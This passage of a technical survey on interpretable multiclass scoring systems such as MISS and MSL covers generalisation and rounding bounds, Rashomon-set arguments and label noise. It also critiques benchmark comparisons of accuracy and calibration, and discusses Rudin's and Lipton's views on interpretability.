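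Take a table like those of MISS, with three classes, at most five of 50 candidate features, points from −5 to 5 and biases from −20 to 20. A row can take 11³ = 1,331 forms, one of which is all zeros, and the biases can take 41³ forms. The number of tables is

$$|\mathcal{L}| = 41^3 \sum_{r=0}^{5}\binom{50}{r}\,1330^{\,r} \approx 6.1\times10^{26}.$$

The natural logarithm of this number is 61.7, and ln(1/0.05) is 3.0. With 242 training cases and 95% confidence, the margin is √(64.7/484), or about 0.37. A table that gets 20% of the training cases wrong might then get up to 57% of new cases wrong. This is a weak guarantee, since random guessing among three classes gets 67% wrong. With four classes there are about 4 × 10³³ tables, but with 6,454 training cases the margin is only about 0.08.

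Changing one limit at a time in the three-class example shows which ones matter:

| Setting, with 242 cases | Margin |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.37 |
| 100 candidate features instead of 50 | 0.38 |
| Up to ten rows instead of five | 0.47 |
| Points from −1 to 1 instead of −5 to 5 | 0.30 |
| A single table fixed before seeing the data | 0.08 |

Extra rows widen the margin far more than extra candidates do. The margin covers the worst case over all the tables at once, so the actual gap is usually much smaller. But this also means the margin holds however the developer found the table, even if the solver stopped with a large optimality gap.

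The count also includes many tables that make identical predictions. Ustun and Rudin tighten the two-class bound by counting scorecards as one if their points are multiples of each other. In a multiclass table, counting rows or biases as one if they differ by a constant reduces the margin from 0.37 to 0.34.

The bound requires the 50 features to be fixed in advance, so it does not cover cut-offs chosen from the same data. A developer can choose the cut-offs on separate cases, or count every cut-off the method could have chosen. With 50 numeric variables and a preset grid of 100 cut-offs for each, the second option gives 5,000 candidate features and raises the margin to 0.43. *A Provable Algorithm for Learning Interpretable Scoring Systems* (Sokolovska, Chevaleyre and Zucker, 2018) gives theoretical guarantees for a method that learns the bins and their points together.

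The bound is also too loose to be useful for probabilities. For cross-entropy, the same argument multiplies the margin by the largest possible loss, which is about 91 for this three-class table. This gives a margin of 33, whereas assigning every class an equal probability has a loss of only 1.1. The bound also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the training cases, and that the training cases are independent. The copies that Grzeszczyk and colleagues add to balance the classes therefore don't count towards *N*.

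### How large the points need to be

Another theorem of Ustun and Rudin concerns the accuracy lost by using whole numbers. It starts from any two-class linear classifier with decimal weights *w* on *P* features. Let $\gamma_{\min}$ be the smallest distance of any training case from the boundary between the classes, $|w^Tx|/\lVert w\rVert$, and let $X_{\max}$ be the length of the longest feature vector. For binary features, that length is the square root of the largest number of features present in one case. If the points can range from −Λ to Λ, with

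$$\Lambda > \frac{X_{\max}\sqrt{P}}{2\,\gamma_{\min}},$$

then some whole-number scorecard makes no more training errors than the original classifier.

This follows from scaling the weight vector to length Λ and then rounding each weight to the nearest integer. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a point, so it changes each case's total by at most $X_{\max}\sqrt{P}/2$. Before rounding, every total was further than that from zero, so none changes sign.

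The earlier example had weights of 0.4, 0.4 and −0.6. If we exclude cases with none of the features, whose total is exactly zero, the smallest distance is 0.2/0.825, or 0.243. Λ must then exceed 6.2, so points up to 7 are enough, and rounding gives 3, 3 and −5. Points of 2, 2 and −3 also work, so the theorem's bound is higher than necessary in this example.

In real data, a few cases usually lie very close to the boundary, which makes the required Λ very large. A corollary lets the developer ignore the closest *k* − 1 cases by using the *k*-th smallest distance instead of the smallest, which adds at most *k* − 1 training errors. With 1,000 training cases, using the 11th smallest distance adds at most ten errors, lowering training accuracy by at most one percentage point.

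This is still a weak guarantee for small scorecards. With five binary features, no bias and points up to 5, it requires a distance of more than 0.5 if any case has all five features. It also compares scorecards with a classifier that uses the same features, so it doesn't limit the accuracy lost by dropping features. Ustun and Rudin prove it only for two classes. In a multiclass table, the rounding errors in two columns can add up, so the same argument would need points about twice as large.

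Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, acknowledge that using small integers reduces accuracy somewhat in practice. They argue that the approximations other methods use to obtain accuracy or sparsity often lead to a larger loss.

### When many models are almost equally good

Neither theorem explains why a five-row table should perform nearly as well as a model that uses every feature. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) offers an explanation based on the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

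Suppose the complex class contains all linear models with decimal weights and the simple class contains the scoring systems among them. Let $L^*$ be the lowest true loss in the complex class. If at least one scoring system has a true loss within γ of $L^*$, then with probability at least 1 − ε the best scoring system has

$$\text{training loss} \le L^* + \gamma + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2N}},$$

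where *b* is the largest possible loss. The last term is small because it depends on the luck of only one scoring system. The finite-class bound then limits how much worse the chosen scoring system can do on new cases. This theorem holds for any bounded loss, and so for any number of classes.

It is harder to establish whether a good scoring system exists. Semenova and colleagues first treat the class of simple models as a random sample from the class of complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a random sample of 526 has about a 0.5% chance of containing none of them. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain about 5,200 models to keep the chance that low.

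They acknowledge that nobody forms a simple class this way. Another theorem instead assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that small changes to a model change its loss only slightly. Under these assumptions, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models. The first assumption is doubtful for scoring systems. A logistic regression that spreads its weight over 50 features may have no five-row scoring table close to it, in which case the theorem does not apply.

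Nobody can check directly whether a scoring system is within γ of the best true loss, because the true loss is unknown. Semenova and colleagues suggest first running several standard algorithms. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and the slower search for a simple model is more likely to be worthwhile.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, connect large Rashomon sets to outcomes that are partly random, such as whether a released prisoner will reoffend. Their results are for two classes. If each label flips with probability ρ, a model's error rate changes from *L* to

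$$L_\rho = \rho + (1-2\rho)L .$$

When 20% of labels flip, the error rates of two models rise from 10% and 15% to 26% and 29%. The gap between them shrinks from five points to three, so a Rashomon set with a tolerance of three points would now include the weaker model.

Noise also makes training error less reliable. The variance of the first model's errors rises from 0.09 to 0.19, which widens the likely gap between training and test performance. An analyst who notices this gap in validation will choose a simpler class of models, and in simpler classes a larger share of the models tends to be good. Semenova and colleagues prove this last step for decision trees under certain assumptions and find the same pattern in 19 datasets. For ridge regression, they prove that noise in the features raises the Rashomon ratio. They say the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets is supported more by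 experiments than by theory.

Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, give a more exact result that covers two-class scoring systems such as SLIM. Minimising error plus a sparsity penalty of C₀ on noisy labels is equivalent, on average, to using clean labels with a penalty of

$$\frac{C_0}{1-2\rho}.$$

In the earlier SLIM example with 1,000 cases and a C₀ of 0.005, flipping 20% of the labels raises the effective penalty to 0.0083. A feature then has to prevent more than eight errors on clean labels, instead of more than five. The same calculation works for *K* classes if a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the others, with the penalty divided by 1 − *K*ρ/(*K* − 1). The result matters little for MISS, which minimises cross-entropy and has a negligible penalty.

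How reassuring this is depends on the source of the noise. If the outcome itself is random, no model can recover the lost accuracy, but if clerks recorded it wrongly, the complex model may still be five points better at predicting what really happened. The pressure towards simpler models also weakens with more data, because random variation in the training error shrinks.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues from this work that noisy tabular problems generally have no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. She adds that the effect may be weaker where labels are nearly certain, as in image recognition, and that plain linear models can be too simple. They cannot represent a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off, though a scoring system with several age cut-offs can.

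### Features that matter only in combination

An additive table cannot represent some combinations of features, whatever its cut-offs and points. Suppose drug 1 works only in patients with a certain gene variant and drug 2 works only in patients without it. Every patient gets one of the drugs, and the four groups below are equally large. Let *b* be the lead that "recovers" has over "no change" from the biases alone, *u* the amount that the row for drug 1 adds to this lead, and *v* the amount that the row for the variant adds.

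| Drug | Variant | Outcome | Lead of "recovers" | Must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | recovers | *b* | positive |
| 1 | no | no change | *b* + *u* | negative |
| 2 | yes | no change | *b* + *v* | negative |
| 1 | yes | recovers | *b* + *u* + *v* | positive |

The first and last leads sum to 2*b* + *u* + *v*, which must be positive, but the middle two have the same sum, which must be negative. The contradiction remains if the points are large or fractional, or if the table has a column for a third outcome. An additive table can classify at most three of the four groups correctly (75% accuracy), while a small decision tree reaches 100%. A table trained on cross-entropy does worse, because its best solution gives every patient a 50% chance of recovery.

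Noise narrows this gap but does not close it. If 20% of outcomes flip at random, the tree's error is 20% and the best additive table's is 35%. A Rashomon set with a tolerance of five percentage points would contain the tree but no additive table.

One extra binary feature, "the drug suits the variant", solves the problem with a single row. But the developer has to think of it, because neither original feature predicts anything alone. Adding such a feature for each of the 1,225 pairs of 50 features would raise the three-class margin from 0.37 to 0.41.

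### Formal results on the price of interpretability

*Disciplining Deliberation* defines the conflict in the same terms as the Rashomon argument: *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) locates a trade-off wherever the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse when this lowers accuracy, mainly for two classes. They treat interpretability as a restriction to a smaller set of models and divide the error into two parts. The error of the best model in the set can only rise under the restriction. The extra error from learning with limited data may fall. Made-up numbers show how the balance can change:

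| | All models | Interpretable models |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the best model | 10% | 14% |
| Extra error with 500 cases | 8% | 2% |
| Total with 500 cases | 18% | 16% |
| Extra error with 50,000 cases | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Total with 50,000 cases | 10.8% | 14.2% |

The restriction helps with the small dataset but hurts with the large one. The analysis assumes that the set of interpretable models does not depend on the training data, so choosing cut-offs from those data also violates this assumption.

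Dziugaite and colleagues also show that a restriction can make learning harder for a computer. Their example is a rule that predicts "yes" if a case meets all the conditions on at least one of three lists. No fast algorithm can reliably learn such a rule in this short form unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The rule becomes easy to learn when rewritten as one very long list of conditions, but that list is hard to read. An exact search for a points table can be similarly hard, and the developer may then have to accept a table worse than the best one the limits allow.

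Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, reach the most pessimistic conclusion. They study simple rules for ranking applicants, which group people who share certain feature values and score everyone in a group by the group's average quality. For example, a college that ignores admission essays gives the same score to applicants who differ only in their essays, so it overlooks disadvantaged students who write excellent ones. They prove that for every such rule, there is a more complex one that does at least as well at every admission rate, both in the average quality of those admitted and in the share from the disadvantaged group. At some rate, the more complex rule is strictly better on both.

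The proof assumes that applicants with the same features are equally qualified regardless of group, that the disadvantaged group is rarer among better-qualified applicants, and that no two averages are equal by chance. It also assumes the true averages are known, so a shortage of data never harms the complex rule.

The theorem would cover a lookup table that gives each of the 32 combinations of five binary features its own average. It does not directly cover scoring systems, because they merge combinations that have the same total. For example, CHADS2 gives one point to a patient with only hypertension and one point to a patient with only diabetes, so no fixed set of feature values picks out exactly the patients with that total.

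## Benchmark comparisons of accuracy and calibration

Researchers have to measure how much accuracy a five-row table loses on a particular dataset because they cannot derive it from theory. Two benchmarks measure this loss for points tables with three or more classes. Grzeszczyk and colleagues published the first with MISS in January 2024, and Heid and colleagues published the second with MSL in 2025.

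### The MISS benchmark

Grzeszczyk and colleagues ran MISS on eight datasets, three with two classes and five with three or four. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the cases into five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other four. They allowed 90 minutes for learning each table, which could have at most five rows.

The five multiclass tasks are to identify the species of 150 irises, identify the grape variety of 178 wines, grade heart disease in 303 patients, classify 353 patients by type of pulmonary hypertension (none, arterial or other), and assign 8,068 customers to four segments. Only the heart disease grades have a natural order.

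The next table gives the mean AUC and its standard deviation across the five parts. Logistic regression can use any number of features, and FasterRisk trains one scorecard per class. The black box is the better of random forest and XGBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees.

| AUC | MISS | Logistic regression | FasterRisk | Better black box | Gap between MISS and black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
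| Iris | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0 |
| Wine | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Heart disease | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Pulmonary hypertension | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.74 ± 0.07 | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Customers | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.77 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.05 |

The F1 scores, which depend only on the predicted class, differ more:

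| F1 | MISS | Logistic regression | FasterRisk | Better black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Wine | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Heart disease | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Pulmonary hypertension | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Customers | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Grzeszczyk and colleagues conclude that MISS performs on par with other interpretable methods. This is fair for heart disease and for iris species, which almost any method can tell apart. MISS does clearly worse than logistic regression on the two hardest tasks. It doesn't beat FasterRisk by more than 0.01 on either measure on any task.

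MISS had a higher AUC than an ordinary decision tree on all five multiclass datasets, by as much as 0.11 on heart disease. But the tree had a higher F1 on pulmonary hypertension (0.53) and customers (0.49). Surprisingly, unit weighting, which keeps only the sign of each logistic regression weight, beat MISS on pulmonary hypertension with an AUC of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.52, though it could use more than five features.

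### Problems with the comparison

Most of the datasets are very small. Each test part contains 30 irises, 36 wines, 61 heart patients or 71 patients with suspected pulmonary hypertension, so misclassifying one more iris lowers accuracy by more than three percentage points. Standard errors can be estimated roughly by treating the five test parts as independent. The AUC gap of 0.06 on pulmonary hypertension is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The F1 gap of 0.13 between MISS and logistic regression on the same patients is more than three standard errors. Only the customer data, with about 1,600 cases in each test part, are large enough to show an AUC gap of 0.05 clearly.

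The methods were also allowed different numbers of features. MISS could use five in total, but FasterRisk could use five for each class, or 15 for three classes and 20 for four. One-versus-rest RiskSLIM could use ten for each class, although the heart disease scorecards printed in the paper have only five rows each. FasterRisk's advantage may therefore come from its extra features. But RiskSLIM was allowed even more and did no better than MISS on the customer data, where both had an AUC of 0.74. A fair test would limit every method to the same number of distinct features.

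Grzeszczyk and colleagues tried several ways of choosing cut-offs and reported the best results. If they selected these by performance on the test data, the published figures are somewhat too high for every method. They also describe binarising each dataset and mention no exception for the black boxes, so random forest and XGBoost were probably trained on binary features too. If so, the gaps in the first table don't include any accuracy lost through binarisation. The black boxes were also modest, with at most 100 trees each.

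Some of the baseline results look like errors. RuleList, a method that learns a list of if-then rules, has an AUC of 0.23 on the two-class diabetes data, where guessing would give 0.5. It also scores 0.27 on a two-class version of the pulmonary hypertension data, 0.47 on the three-class version and 0.46 on the customer data. Its F1 scores are normal, so its predictions were not that bad. On the two-class data, attaching each probability to the wrong class would explain the low AUCs. Swapping the probabilities back would give AUCs of 0.77 and 0.73, close to the decision tree's 0.77 and 0.78.

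RiskSLIM's AUC of 0.40 on the two-class pulmonary hypertension data probably has a different cause. Its search had probably made almost no progress when its 20 minutes ran out, since its optimality gap was still 0.97. Its F1 of 0.89 and calibration error of 0.18 are also close to those of a model that gives every patient a 100% probability of disease. Because 287 of the 353 patients have the disease, that model has an F1 of 0.90 and a calibration error of 0.19. No method in the benchmark had an F1 above 0.90 on this dataset, so F1 is useless for comparing them there.

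### The MSL benchmark and the effect of time limits

Heid and colleagues split each of six datasets at random 20 times, using two thirds of the cases for training. Three have unordered multiclass labels: the wines, 3,611 footballers in four positions, and a version of the customer data with 6,665 cases. They measured accuracy after each row of an MSL table because a user can stop at any row.

A separate MISS table was trained for each number of features, once with a limit of 90 seconds per table and once with a limit of 30 minutes. The football data has 11 features, so the longer limit allows up to five and a half hours of training per split. The whole benchmark took more than 40 hours with 12 processes running in parallel, and MISS accounted for most of that time.

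Heid and colleagues plot most of their results instead of tabulating them. They describe MSL as generally slightly less accurate than the alternatives. On the footballers dataset, MISS with a 90-second time limit stopped improving after three features and was hardly better than MSL. With 30 minutes it was considerably more accurate, but it still ran out of time on the larger tables, and its accuracy fell slightly after the eighth feature.

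On the customer data, the accuracy of MISS fell as it was allowed more features. If the solver finishes, extra features should not raise the training loss, because an eight-row table can include the best five-row table and leave three rows empty. Overfitting could still lower accuracy on new customers, but Heid and colleagues say that even the 30-minute time limit was too short, and the large remaining optimality gaps support this explanation. A developer could reduce the problem by starting each search from the best smaller table, so that the training loss never gets worse.

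Grzeszczyk and colleagues' examples for the customer data show a milder form of the same problem. Their five-row table has an AUC of 0.75, while their nine-row table, which includes two rows that have no effect, has an AUC of 0.74. More rows may well help on these data, but MISS would need a better search to show it.

Two aspects of the MSL benchmark make its accuracy figures hard to interpret. First, the program breaks ties at random instead of showing all the tied classes, which lowers MSL's measured accuracy, especially after the first few rows. Second, logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost received only the features that MSL had already chosen. If MSL left out a useful feature, the other models could not use it either, so the small differences in accuracy do not show that MSL nearly matches a black-box model with access to all the features.

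On the three two-class datasets, MISS did well on breast cancer and diabetes but poorly on liver disease, where 71% of the people in the dataset have the disease. MSL was slightly less accurate on these datasets than PSL, its two-class predecessor.

### Calibration

Calibration is where MISS compares best. The next table averages the expected calibration errors that Grzeszczyk and colleagues report for the five multiclass datasets.

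| Method | Mean ECE |
|---|---|
| MISS | 0.08 |
| FasterRisk, one-versus-rest | 0.08 |
| XGBoost | 0.09 |
| Random forest | 0.09 |
| RiskSLIM, one-versus-rest | 0.09 |
| Decision tree | 0.12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 |
| Unit weighting | 0.18 |

Unit weighting ranks cases acceptably but gives poor probabilities, as crude rounding did in Ustun and Rudin's two-class experiments. On the customer dataset, unit weighting has an AUC only 0.03 below that of MISS, but its calibration error is 0.15, compared with 0.05 for MISS.

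MISS had the lowest calibration error outright on one of the eight datasets, the three-class pulmonary hypertension data, and tied for the lowest on two others, although Grzeszczyk and colleagues say it often has the lowest. Its error was 0.14 on both the pulmonary hypertension and heart disease data, which is large for a model that doctors might use to estimate risk.

Logistic regression's high average error comes mainly from the iris dataset, where its error was 0.24. Without that dataset, its average error is 0.10. Grzeszczyk and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise F1, which depends only on which class gets the highest probability. A heavily penalised regression can therefore identify nearly every iris correctly but give the right species a probability of only 60%, say. Tuning for cross-entropy would have made the comparison fairer.

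Adding copies of cases from the smaller classes also distorts the probabilities. In the heart disease data, 164 patients have no disease and 48 have severe disease. If copying makes the classes equal in number, it multiplies the apparent odds of severe disease against none by 164/48, or about 3.4. A model trained on the balanced data will tend to overestimate the probability of severe disease in ordinary patients. The developer can correct this by changing only the biases, adding to each one the logarithm of the class's true share divided by its share of the training data. Here, that lowers the score for severe disease relative to no disease by ln 3.4, or about 1.2 points, which a table of whole numbers would have to round to 1.

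Part of the measured calibration error may be due to chance. Suppose the 71 patients in a test part are sorted into ten groups of about seven. Even if everybody's true chance of the outcome is 50% and the model predicts 50%, the observed share in a group will miss 50% by an average of about 16 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.16. Statisticians can correct for this, and Heid and colleagues did. Grzeszczyk and colleagues used the same software but do not mention a correction. With groups this small, the differences between 0.14 and 0.17 in the pulmonary hypertension results mean little.

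The two papers also measure calibration differently. Grzeszczyk and colleagues' class-by-class average does not penalise separate scorecards whose probabilities do not add up to 100%. Heid and colleagues check only the probability of the predicted class. A model that is right in 80% of the cases where it gives the predicted class a probability of 80% does well on their measure, even if it divides the other 20% badly between the remaining classes.

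On that measure, most methods, including MSL, had low errors at every stage. MISS was slightly worse when few features were available and very bad on the customer data, again because it ran out of time. In Grzeszczyk and colleagues' version of that task, with more time and fewer features, its error was only 0.05. Training on cross-entropy therefore does not guarantee good probabilities unless the solver has time to find a good table.

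### Wider comparisons, boosted trees and TabPFN

Larger benchmarks of interpretable models mostly leave out scoring systems. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The classification part covers seven methods and 79 datasets, with no scoring system and no black-box model for comparison. All 79 datasets have two classes, on the grounds that a multiclass problem can be split into several two-class ones.

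The best classifier, by a small margin, was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a curve for each feature from many small trees and adds the curves together. Naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods, including logistic regression and decision trees, had results that overlapped too much for Billa and colleagues to rank them reliably. They also found no property of the datasets that predicted which method would do best, so a developer who wants to know whether a points table suits a new problem should expect to have to try it.

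Billa and colleagues also found that optimal sparse decision trees, like MISS, were slow to train. These trees, which use an extensive search to keep the tree small, took about 100 times as long to train as ordinary trees. They were much smaller but slightly less accurate.

For a comparison with black boxes, the main source is TabArena, a public benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. According to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), it has 51 tasks, which include two-class, multiclass and numeric prediction. TabArena summarises the results as Elo ratings, which come from chess. The expected share of wins for a model rated *d* points above another is

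$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

*TabArena* (2025) rated EBM at 1292, XGBoost at 1446 and LightGBM, another form of boosted trees, at 1532, after tuning each model's settings and combining several versions of it. At these ratings, XGBoost would be expected to beat EBM on about 71% of tasks and LightGBM on about 80%. EBM is much more flexible than a five-row points table, so a scoring system would probably rank lower still.

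Tabular foundation models have overtaken boosted trees as the strongest black boxes. They are neural networks trained in advance, often on artificial tables, that can make predictions for a new dataset by reading its training cases, without further training. The best known is TabPFN. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports an Elo rating of 1845 for the September 2026 version on TabArena's 38 classification datasets, compared with 1359 for a tuned ensemble of XGBoost models. With that gap, TabPFN-3.5 would be expected to win about 94% of the time. These ratings cannot be combined with those from 2025, because Elo depends on which models are in the pool. Prior Labs' tables do not include an interpretable model.

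Win rates also say nothing about the size of the differences. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) gives AUCs for TabPFN-3, the previous version, and XGBoost:

| Dataset | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.842 | 0.828 |
| Heart disease | 0.901 | 0.885 |
| Breast cancer | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.819 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.759 | 0.792 |

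TabPFN-3 leads by less than 0.02 on the first three and trails by about 0.03 on the two intensive care datasets. It leads more consistently on data about loan defaults. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost, the strongest boosted-tree method in that study, on 13 of 14 datasets.

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of MISS or MSL with a current foundation model. Running one would take little compute, since TabPFN-3.5 takes about two seconds per thousand training cases on Prior Labs' hardware, and the largest dataset in the MISS benchmark has only 8,068 cases. The results above suggest that a foundation model might widen the AUC gap by 0.01 or 0.02 on small medical datasets, though this is only a guess for tasks with several classes.

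Such a study should also test the models on new hospitals or later years. The MISS and MSL benchmarks split their data at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. Prior Labs found that tuned conventional neural networks still beat TabPFN-3.5 on data split by group or by time, though much of the difference came from the largest datasets. It is unknown whether a short points table loses more or less performance than a black box when the population changes.

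### Which restriction costs the accuracy

A single gap between MISS and XGBoost cannot show how much accuracy is lost to each of a points table's four restrictions: additivity, binary features, few rows and whole-number points. A series of models would separate them, with each model adding one restriction to the one before:

| Model | Restriction it adds |
|---|---|
| XGBoost or TabPFN-3.5 on the original features | none |
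| Additive model with a free curve for each feature and class | additivity |
| Multiclass logistic regression on all the binary features | binarisation |
| The best such regression with five features | few features |
| The best whole-number table with five features | integer points |

Additivity is the restriction that existing research isolates best, though only for two classes. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares a purely additive EBM with one that also has terms for pairs of features. Here are the accuracies for five of its ten classification datasets:

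| Dataset | Additive EBM | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.870 |
| HELOC (credit) | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.717 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 0.858 | 0.875 | 0.885 |
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | 0.827 | 0.870 | 0.900 |
| Churn (lost customers) | 0.887 | 0.959 | 0.959 |

On the other five datasets, the additive model was at most 0.007 behind XGBoost in accuracy and sometimes ahead. Its average accuracy over all ten was 0.840, against 0.851 for XGBoost, but on two of the datasets it was more than seven percentage points behind. XGBoost ran with fixed settings, and tuning it might have widened the gap.

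A developer can run the same comparison before building a scoring system. If adding pairs improves an EBM a lot, as it does for the lost customers, the scoring system will probably need some features that combine others.

Binarisation is the least studied of the four for multiclass tables. Measuring its effect separately would require training the same additive model on the original numbers and on the binary features, with no limit on the number of rows. The MISS benchmark cannot measure this effect if its black-box models were also given only binary features. Grzeszczyk and colleagues say that MISS's performance depends heavily on how they chose the cut-offs.

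If the black boxes were trained on binary features, we can use the MISS results to split the remaining loss roughly in two. On the customer data, AUC falls from 0.79 for the black boxes to 0.77 for logistic regression and 0.74 for MISS. The first drop is roughly the loss from requiring an additive model, and the second combines the losses from using few features, integer points and an unfinished search. For pulmonary hypertension, the figures are 0.75, 0.74 and 0.69, so nearly all the loss comes from the second drop. However, these drops are about as large as the noise in these small samples, and on heart disease logistic regression did better than the black boxes.

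Integer points are probably not the main cause. One-versus-rest FasterRisk also uses small integers and reached 0.73 on pulmonary hypertension. For ordered classes, AutoScore-Ordinal lost more from dropping variables than from rounding. The developer could settle the question for MISS by keeping the five features of each published table, replacing the integer points with the best decimal weights, and measuring the difference on the same test cases.

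The MSL benchmark already includes something close to this test. At each stage, Heid and colleagues gave logistic regression the features that MSL had chosen, so the difference in accuracy between the two methods comes from MSL's small whole numbers and its rule that earlier points never change. The difference between logistic regression and XGBoost on those features reflects logistic regression's restriction to adding up the features' effects. Readers could calculate both differences if the accuracies were published as numbers.

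The four losses in performance also depend on each other, so the order of the models in the series matters. Without a limit on the number of rows, a developer can approximate a smooth curve with ten cut-offs and lose little accuracy. In a five-row table, a second cut-off for age takes the place of another feature, so binarisation reduces accuracy more. Sharing features between classes is a further restriction. A developer could measure its effect by comparing one five-row table with separate scorecards of five rows each, but would have to use the same learning method for both and, in each case, train all the points together.

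## Why scoring systems are said to be more interpretable, and the objections

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and co-author of SLIM and RiskSLIM, argues that people usually don't have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. Many would accept a slightly less accurate one. Rudin's examples and most of the replies concern two-class models. With three or more classes, a reader has more to take in, and some of the objections become stronger.

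### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people deciding on matters such as bail or medical treatment should use interpretable models, not black boxes with post-hoc explanations. An explanation that reproduced everything a black box computes would make the black box unnecessary, and any simpler explanation must be wrong in places. For example, an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which.

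An explanation can also predict a model's output well while using features the model does not use. COMPAS is a proprietary American system that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model, found that this model used race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so the simple model could have used race as a substitute for them even if COMPAS did not use race.

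This argument applies to explanations that imitate a whole black box, but not to narrower statements that anyone with access to the black box can check, such as "you would have got the loan if you had owed $1,000 less". Rudin objects to these because the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for the applicant, and because the statement doesn't help anyone weigh a fact that the model leaves out. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Many judges may not know this, but on a scorecard they could see that no row covers it.

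Rudin also argues that mistakes are harder to find in complex models. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per form, and if people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of such forms contain at least one error, compared with 5% of forms with five entries. Each entry in a short form usually matters more, though, so a single error is more likely to change the prediction. A post-hoc explanation adds a second model to check, and when the explanation looks odd, either model may be wrong.

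Finally, Rudin claims that an equally accurate simple model often exists. She supports this with the argument from large Rashomon sets and several examples. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. In a 2018 contest on credit default, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes with explanations. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by correcting the data, and interpretable models helped them do this.

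None of these examples has three or more unordered classes, but Zhang and colleagues compared an additive model (points tables are one kind) with boosted trees on five datasets with interpretable features and 3 to 12 classes. On four of them, the additive model's balanced accuracy was within 0.03 of the trees'. On the fifth, which classifies forest cover, the additive model reached 0.54 and the trees 0.94. Another kind of interpretable model might have done better, but meaningful features alone do not guarantee that a simple additive model will match a black box.

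### What the multiclass papers claim

Grzeszczyk and colleagues argue that a MISS table is easy to understand because all classes share one list of features, the points are small whole numbers, a user can classify a case on paper, and the class scores are comparable. Heid and colleagues add that points from 1 to 3 can stand for weak, medium and strong evidence. They also warn that a transparent model may take more mental effort to use than a black box, which could discourage people from using it.

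Anyone can check from the table that the classes share features and that the numbers are small. The scores can be compared to choose a class, but reading points as evidence for a class can mislead, because a class can gain points and still become less likely. Grzeszczyk and colleagues infer from the table's form that people understand it, and report no test on users.

### Turning "interpretable" into claims that can fail

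Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complains that researchers call models interpretable without saying what they mean. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which Billa and colleagues still used in 2026 to sort the models in their benchmark:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take in the whole model and work through a prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that the size of a model and the number of steps for one prediction can differ greatly.
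- **Decomposability:** every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* gives the usual argument that additive models qualify, which is that each feature enters only one term, independently of the others.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand how the learning method behaves, for example because they can prove that it always reaches a unique solution.

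By these standards, a five-row MISS table does well on simulatability. It is less decomposable, because the meaning of a number depends on the others in its row. It has little algorithmic transparency when the solver runs out of time, because the result then depends on the time limit and the computer.

Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable in itself. A linear model with thousands of features may be harder to follow than a small neural network.

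Researchers can test simulatability and decomposability with questions that have right and wrong answers. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey in which people had to pick a formula's output from several options, and then judge how the formula behaves when one variable changes within a range. Such tests have no standard protocol.

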